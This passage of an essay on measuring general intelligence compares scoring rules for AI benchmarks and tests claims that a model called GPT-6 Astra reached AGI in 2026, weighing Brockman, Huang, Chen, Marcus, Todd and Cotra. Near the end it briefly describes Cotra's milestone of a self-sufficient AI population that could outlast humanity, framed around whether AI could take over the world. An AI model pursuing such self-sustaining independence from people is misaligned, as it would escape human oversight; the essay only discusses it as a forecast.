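The average over the range is much less sensitive to this choice, which makes it a better measure than the geometric mean alone. For the system with nine domains at 100 and one at 0, the average is about 38 with Fourati's tiny number and about 36 without it. But it still ranks this system below one that scores 40 in every domain, and that ranking would be hard to defend to someone who needed help with mathematics.

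Fourati's measure gives much more weight to progress in the weakest domain than the arithmetic mean does. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 for memory storage and matches GPT-5 in everything else. Its arithmetic mean would rise only from 58 to 61, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to 55. A company trying to raise its score would have a strong reason to work on memory, which is probably where the effort should go.

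Fourati mainly argues that mental abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs long-term memory, so a system with one severe weakness can't make proper use of its strengths. Khoja and Hiscott similarly suggest that a system may be only as capable as its weakest ability allows. Fourati also points to the correlations between human abilities, which psychologists call the positive manifold.

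The positive manifold is weak support for this, since correlations among people don't show that a machine needs all of the same abilities.

The argument from dependence is stronger, but if poor memory made a system bad at reasoning, it should do badly on reasoning tests, and the mean would fall without any change to the formula. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning and 10 for mathematics with no lasting memory, probably because the tests were short. The weakness would matter more in a job that lasts for months. A judge can measure this effect by including some long tasks, which is more informative than using a formula that assumes that poor memory weakens other abilities.

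Fourati also offers some outside evidence. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24 than to its 58. GPT-4 scored 6 per cent on a hard reasoning benchmark, which is close to its 7. These matches don't prove much, because a benchmark's makers can raise or lower everyone's percentage by changing how hard the questions are.

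A strict formula also gives strange results when it is applied to the parts of each domain. Fourati recalculates each domain with a geometric mean, and GPT-4's general knowledge score drops from 80 to 6 because the model got nothing for culture. An adult who had mastered arithmetic, algebra, geometry and probability but forgotten all their calculus would see the same drop in mathematics. Fourati takes the low scores as a sign that even 24 per cent is too generous to GPT-5. But the formula would also give very low scores to many ordinary people, so it is a poor way to compare a machine with them.

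### When a strength can make up for a weakness

Using a strength to make up for a weakness is fair if the task gets done. Many deaf people follow speech by reading lips, and a model that does a job well from its notes deserves the same credit they do.

*A Definition of AGI* is stricter about this because its test is meant to identify which abilities a system has. For example, it criticizes the use of search tools to look up facts, since this can hide how often a model invents facts when it relies on memory. That is a good reason to forbid searching in a test of memory, but a test of whether a system can write an accurate report should allow both the system and people to search.

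If the claim is that a machine has a person's range, success at one task, such as proving a difficult theorem, shouldn't make up for failure at another, such as remembering a client's name. The share of medians and the ten-domain total both limit this kind of compensation, because neither gives extra credit for superhuman results. In the ten-domain total, a model far better than any mathematician gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that just passes. But either measure can still give a high score to a system that fails completely in one area.

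The remedy is the minimum for each ability that a comparison with a typical individual already needs. Such a floor could require the machine to stay out of the bottom 1 per cent of people in every faculty. It has to be that low because a higher one would exclude too many humans. If it were the bottom 5 per cent and the ten faculties were unrelated, the share of people who fell below it in at least one faculty would be:

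1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

With the floor at 1 per cent, the share can't be more than 10 per cent, however the faculties are related. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so it would almost certainly have fallen below the floor.

A floor isn't enough by itself, since a system could clear it in every faculty and still reach hardly any medians. The judge should therefore report both results. In the 70-task example, the report might say that the machine reaches more medians than about 85 per cent of people but falls below the floor in memory.

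## Working through a claim that AGI has arrived

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing about GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

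Anyone checking the claim therefore has to make the choices it leaves open about the body, the comparison group, the tasks, the conditions and the scoring.

### What Brockman and Huang said

A reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He answered that the term no longer had any bearing on the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept at the level of mission or spirit, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Brockman's description gives no way to test whether a model has reached AGI, but he also singled out Astra's ability to operate a computer, which people can test.

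Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The Next Web (2026) reports that Lochmiller had called the town "the birthplace of AGI", and that Huang's post also mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips that trained Astra. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Huang clearly does, and so does Brockman. Their incentives are a good reason to ask them for evidence, but don't make them wrong.

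Huang had also claimed in March that AGI "has already been achieved" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). If that was true, AGI can't have arrived with a model released in September, unless he had changed what he meant by AGI.

The consultancy Forrester also says that AGI has arrived, but it set its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own software tools. It finds that Astra builds tools, learns within a single session and collaborates unreliably. Setting criteria in advance is good practice, but Forrester places Astra at the lowest of its four stages, which requires a system to work only "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system that did only that would not be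 general in any of the senses compared so far.

### What Astra's results cover

AGI Society compared Astra against tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, including the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test and Wozniak's coffee test. It also collected Astra's scores on current benchmarks, most of them reported by OpenAI. The table combines some of these scores with other figures from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. "No result" means neither the announcement nor ARC Prize's report on Astra includes one.

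| Ability | Evidence on Astra | Human results to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Learning unfamiliar games | Fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Yes, from people who finished the level |
| Using a computer | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | None in the announcement |
| Office automation | 41.4% on AutomationBench | None in the announcement |
| Professional tasks | 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | None in the announcement |
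| Advanced mathematics | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | None in the announcement |
| Finding a passage in a very long text | 96.3% at the longest lengths tested | None in the announcement |
| Passing for a person in conversation | Results from earlier GPT models only | Yes, for GPT-4.5 |
| Remembering things for weeks | No result | None |
| Comforting or persuading people | No result | None |
| Recognising sounds | No result | None |
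| Making coffee in a strange kitchen | No result | None |

Only the game results compare Astra directly with people. The other percentages are shares of the marks available on each test, so we can't tell from them how many people Astra would beat. An average office worker might score 20 per cent on AutomationBench or 90, so Astra's 41.4 could be well above or well below average. The OSWorld score also gives credit for partly finished tasks, so it doesn't mean that Astra completed 72.6 per cent of them.

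Astra also doesn't lead on every benchmark. In OpenAI's own tables, a rival's model, Claude Fable 5.1, beats it by 65.0 per cent to 57.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Claude Fable 5.1 also leads by 65.7 to 61.2 on an index that combines many benchmarks. If results like these were enough to make Astra an AGI, the case for calling Claude Fable 5.1 one would be at least as good. TNW adds that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch, so it is worth checking for a later version before quoting them.

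AGI Society relies on what it calls "prior GPT evidence" for two of the oldest tests, the Turing test and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test asks whether a machine can produce something that its designers can't explain by its design. This was a demanding condition for a program whose authors had written every rule, but it is much easier for a language model to meet. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says in Johnson's article that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. On a literal reading, almost any decent poem by a language model would pass, so the test is a poor guide to the breadth of a model's abilities.

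### Other systems' abilities and famous proofs

Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. AGI Society explains that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Anyone who credits Astra with finding the proof is counting another model's ability as Astra's.

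This mistake can make narrow systems look general. Suppose five programs each pass a different 20 tasks out of 100. Together they pass all 100, but each has a breadth of only 20 per cent. We don't usually make the same mistake with people, such as assuming that a town with a surgeon, an oboist and a plumber has someone who can do all three jobs.

Adding abilities together is fair when the parts work as one system. Musser notes that current language models can call other programs to make up for their weaknesses. If a user can hand over a task and the model finds the right program by itself, the judge should test the whole combination. The Navier–Stokes proof shouldn't be counted among Astra's abilities, because people who used Astra in September did not get the internal model too.

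Using an earlier model's results for a later one is a milder version of the same mistake. Astra can probably hold a conversation at least as well as GPT-4.5, which passed a Turing test in 2025. But further training can change how a model talks, so GPT-4.5's result supports only a reasonable guess about Astra.

Astra does have mathematical results of its own. For more than a decade, the best known result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps, which had stood for more than 80 years.

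These results show great depth but add very little breadth. If proving a theorem is one of 100 equally weighted tasks, a proof can raise the overall score by at most one percentage point, however famous the theorem. If the comparison is with the median adult, a proof adds nothing, since a machine could match that adult without proving anything.

A proof seems to show more than this because a person who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly also find the way to the station, but nobody has shown that the same is true of a model.

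### Chen and colleagues' case, and the reply

Seven months before Astra, Chen and colleagues had argued that language models were already generally intelligent. They looked for evidence at three levels, which Johnson describes:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
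- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make.

Chen and colleagues judged that the best models of the time met the first two. They did not require a model to be free of errors or to manage every cognitive task, because no individual human meets either condition. In effect, they left out the body, compared the model with individual people, and allowed it some serious weaknesses, and their verdict is reasonable given those choices.

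They also remarked, as quoted in Daily Nous, that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". This is true, but it helps their case less than it seems to, because a short conversation, like an IQ test, is much weaker evidence about a machine's other abilities than about a person's.

Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't start tasks on their own, but say that intelligence doesn't require this. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner objected that a generally intelligent system may have to form new goals when circumstances change. To apply the equipment test, a developer can set up a program that prompts a model every hour to look for anything that needs doing. If the model then finds an unpaid invoice and chases it, it lacked only the prompt, but if it checks the accounts every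 hour and never finds the invoice, it lacks a mental ability that most bookkeepers have.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote the best-known reply to Chen and colleagues, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that each benchmark isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and that companies increasingly train models on the benchmarks or on similar material. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of how a model copes with uncertainty or changing aims. They cite a study of medical questions in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after minor changes. The models' accuracy without that information suggests that they weren't relying on it.

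Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons have learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, including ones they had never seen, and nobody concludes that pigeons reason abstractly. This is a good reason not to infer too much from one task, but it isn't a reason to look beyond behaviour when AGI is defined by what a system can do. They themselves appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which depends only on the rewards an agent earns.

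Quattrociocchi and colleagues' most useful example is an experiment on rating the reliability of news sources. Language models often gave the same final ratings as people. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident rating anyway. This difference shows up in the answers, although Quattrociocchi and colleagues present it as a hidden difference in process. An evaluator could detect it by rewarding "I don't know" when the evidence is too weak to support a rating.

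Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from it. Productivity and returns both depend on how quickly companies adopt AI and reorganise their work, as well as on what the technology can do.

Astra's results answer part of this reply. Most of the ARC-AGI-3 games are private, so it is hard to attribute the scores to training on the test. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, outside researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy optimisation of its prompts, but OpenAI says it didn't design its ARC-AGI-3 settings for the benchmark. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive and a genuine advance. He is pleased that it builds symbolic models of the games, an approach he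 has promoted for years, but says the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects the model to perform best where a computer can check the answer and to have plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

### Two lists of weaknesses from early 2026

At about the same time, Todd answered no and listed what models couldn't do. So did Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI. Both wrote about models that have since been replaced several times, so their lists need checking against newer evidence.

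| Weakness | Who listed it | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple web navigation | Todd | Probably out of date: Astra scores 91.5% on BrowseComp, a web-browsing test, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 |
| Novel research, compared with experts | Todd | Out of date for mathematics, given the results on prime gaps |
| Running a small business, such as a vending machine | Both | An AI-run shop lost $62,000 in four months, mostly before Astra's release |
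| Long projects | Both | Improved, but reliability is still a problem |
| Learning on the job and long-term memory | Both | Better note-keeping, but OpenAI gives no results over weeks |
| Knowing how confident to be | Todd | Astra makes fewer false claims about its own abilities than GPT-5.6 Sol; little else |
| Piloting a drone | Todd | No result in OpenAI's announcement |

Huxiu reports that the AI running the San Francisco shop fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately. Todd and Cotra had this kind of weakness in mind, though one shop is a very small sample. Its results also need to be compared with those of human shopkeepers. Most people would notice that the rent was due, but many lose money in their first four months of running a shop.

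Huxiu says that Astra can work for days without help on tasks that combine several occupations. But the length of task it can handle falls from 12 hours at a success rate of 50 per cent to 70 minutes at 80 per cent.

Judging that drop fairly requires human results at the same two success rates. The professionals in the 2025 study of long software tasks succeeded only about half the time, so a judge who requires 80 per cent may be asking more of a machine than skilled people manage. Reliability still matters a great deal when one task depends on another. If a project has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is:

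0.8¹⁰ = 11%

This assumes that nobody notices and corrects mistakes. People usually do, and a fair test would also give the machine time to check its work.

Cotra thought that models did worse on open-ended projects than on single tasks because they fell short on learning on the job and flexible long-term memory. OpenAI has worked on this in Codex, its coding product, where Astra can keep notes when its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) fills up, and can search what came before. It isn't clear from the announcement whether this is enough for a six-month job.

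Todd said that people could call Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI if they liked, and Cotra said the choice of word was "not the most interesting fight". Todd keeps a strict definition because he thinks a system with a narrower range of abilities than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that can do almost everything people do would be more like an addition to the workforce.

Cotra prefers to forecast a different milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population" that could maintain itself and keep making copies even if every human died. It would need robots to run power stations, mine raw materials and build chips. This milestone makes physical abilities a requirement again and drops the comparison with humans, which suits her interest in whether AI could take over the world. She thinks it might happen within five years and probably will within ten.

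### Five verdicts on Astra

The table applies five combinations of choices to Astra as it was in September 2026. "Most tasks" means reaching the comparison group's median on more than half the tasks on a varied list. "A floor everywhere" means scoring above the bottom 1 per cent of the group in every faculty.

| Body | Compared with | Scoring | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Typical adults | Most tasks | Probably yes | Strong results in knowledge, mathematics, coding and new games; human medians lacking for most other abilities |
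| Left out | Typical adults | A floor everywhere | Not shown | No test of memory over weeks, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories |
| Left out | Skilled adults | Most tasks | Probably no | Matched paid professionals on about a fifth of freelance projects |
| Left out | Skilled adults | A floor everywhere | Almost certainly no | The same projects; a single clear failure is enough |
| Counted | Typical adults | A floor everywhere | No | A model without a body can't lift or carry, so no test is needed |

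The first verdict is a judgement, because nobody has given Astra and a representative sample of adults the same varied set of tasks. The standard is lower than it may seem, since a randomly chosen person reaches the median on about half of those tasks. Such a person would struggle with most of the mathematics, science and programming that Astra does well. Astra could therefore be poor at social skill, hearing and memory and still reach the median on more tasks than most people do.

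The second combination is closest to what most people would mean by "as wide a range as the average human", and it has the least evidence. Astra might meet the floor for memory by using its notes. An evaluator could test this by giving the model and some volunteers a part-time job for two months and then asking them about the clients.

The best available evidence for a comparison with skilled adults is the Remote Labor Index, on which Astra scored 20.8 per cent, far below half. But the index is weighted towards design and animation, and Astra would score higher on a list with more mathematics and programming.

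By late November Claude Fable 5.2, at 41.3 per cent, had narrowed the gap, though no model had met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Newer models are therefore closer to passing the third combination but haven't clearly passed it. The second verdict is unchanged because long memory tests are lacking.

Counting the body doesn't always lead to a no. Suppose a machine reaches the median on a share *b* of the tasks that need no body, and that a share *f* of the whole list does need one. Its total is *b* × (1 − *f*), so it matches the average person's 50 per cent as long as:

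f ≤ 1 − (0.5 ÷ b)

If *b* is 86 per cent, as in the earlier example, up to 42 per cent of the list could be lifting, tasting and dancing before the machine fell behind the average person. Under this scoring, a machine that does very well on mental tasks can make up for having no body. Many people will find that odd in a comparison of ranges, which is another reason to set a floor.

### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

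One way to sort these disagreements is to imagine that both sides adopt the same definition and see whether they still disagree.

Todd would probably stop, and so would Chen and colleagues. They wrote within weeks or months of each other about similar models, and both accepted that the models had expert skills and serious gaps. Chen and colleagues allow the gaps because every individual has some, but Todd doesn't, because he thinks the models were worse than almost all humans in those areas. A system that is worse than almost everyone at something also falls below the floor for typical adults, so his verdict doesn't rest only on comparing AI with skilled workers.

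The disagreement in Musser's article is also mostly about words. Agüera y Arcas says that a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of tasks, and that this is enough for AGI. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, says that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact and would learn better than people from much less reading. Each could accept everything the other says about current models. Ben Goertzel complains that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. That isn't an objection under a definition based on the average human, who can't do most of what Goertzel does. To show that Astra falls short, he would need to name something ordinary people can do and Astra can't.

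The dispute over whether AGI has arrived doesn't show that it hasn't, because the dispute may only be about definitions. Huxiu suggests otherwise, on the grounds that a real AGI would end the argument. The lack of a stable definition is also no more reason to deny that Astra has achieved AGI than to affirm it. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, gives that lack as her reason in Information Age for not believing that Astra has.

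Other disagreements are about facts, so they would remain even if everyone used the same definition. Marcus expects Astra's skill at new games to break down in open-ended work, and Brockman evidently doesn't. Two more factual questions are whether Astra's notes can replace a lasting memory and how reliable Astra is over a month-long project.

Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, has made the prediction that is easiest to test. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to Astra can check this by giving it and an eight-year-old the same tasks, excluding those that need hands. How much a failure would matter depends on the scoring. A judge who counts medians would treat one trivial failure as a single task out of hundreds, but Astra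 falls below the floor if the failure shows that it lacks a whole faculty, such as the ability to remember yesterday.
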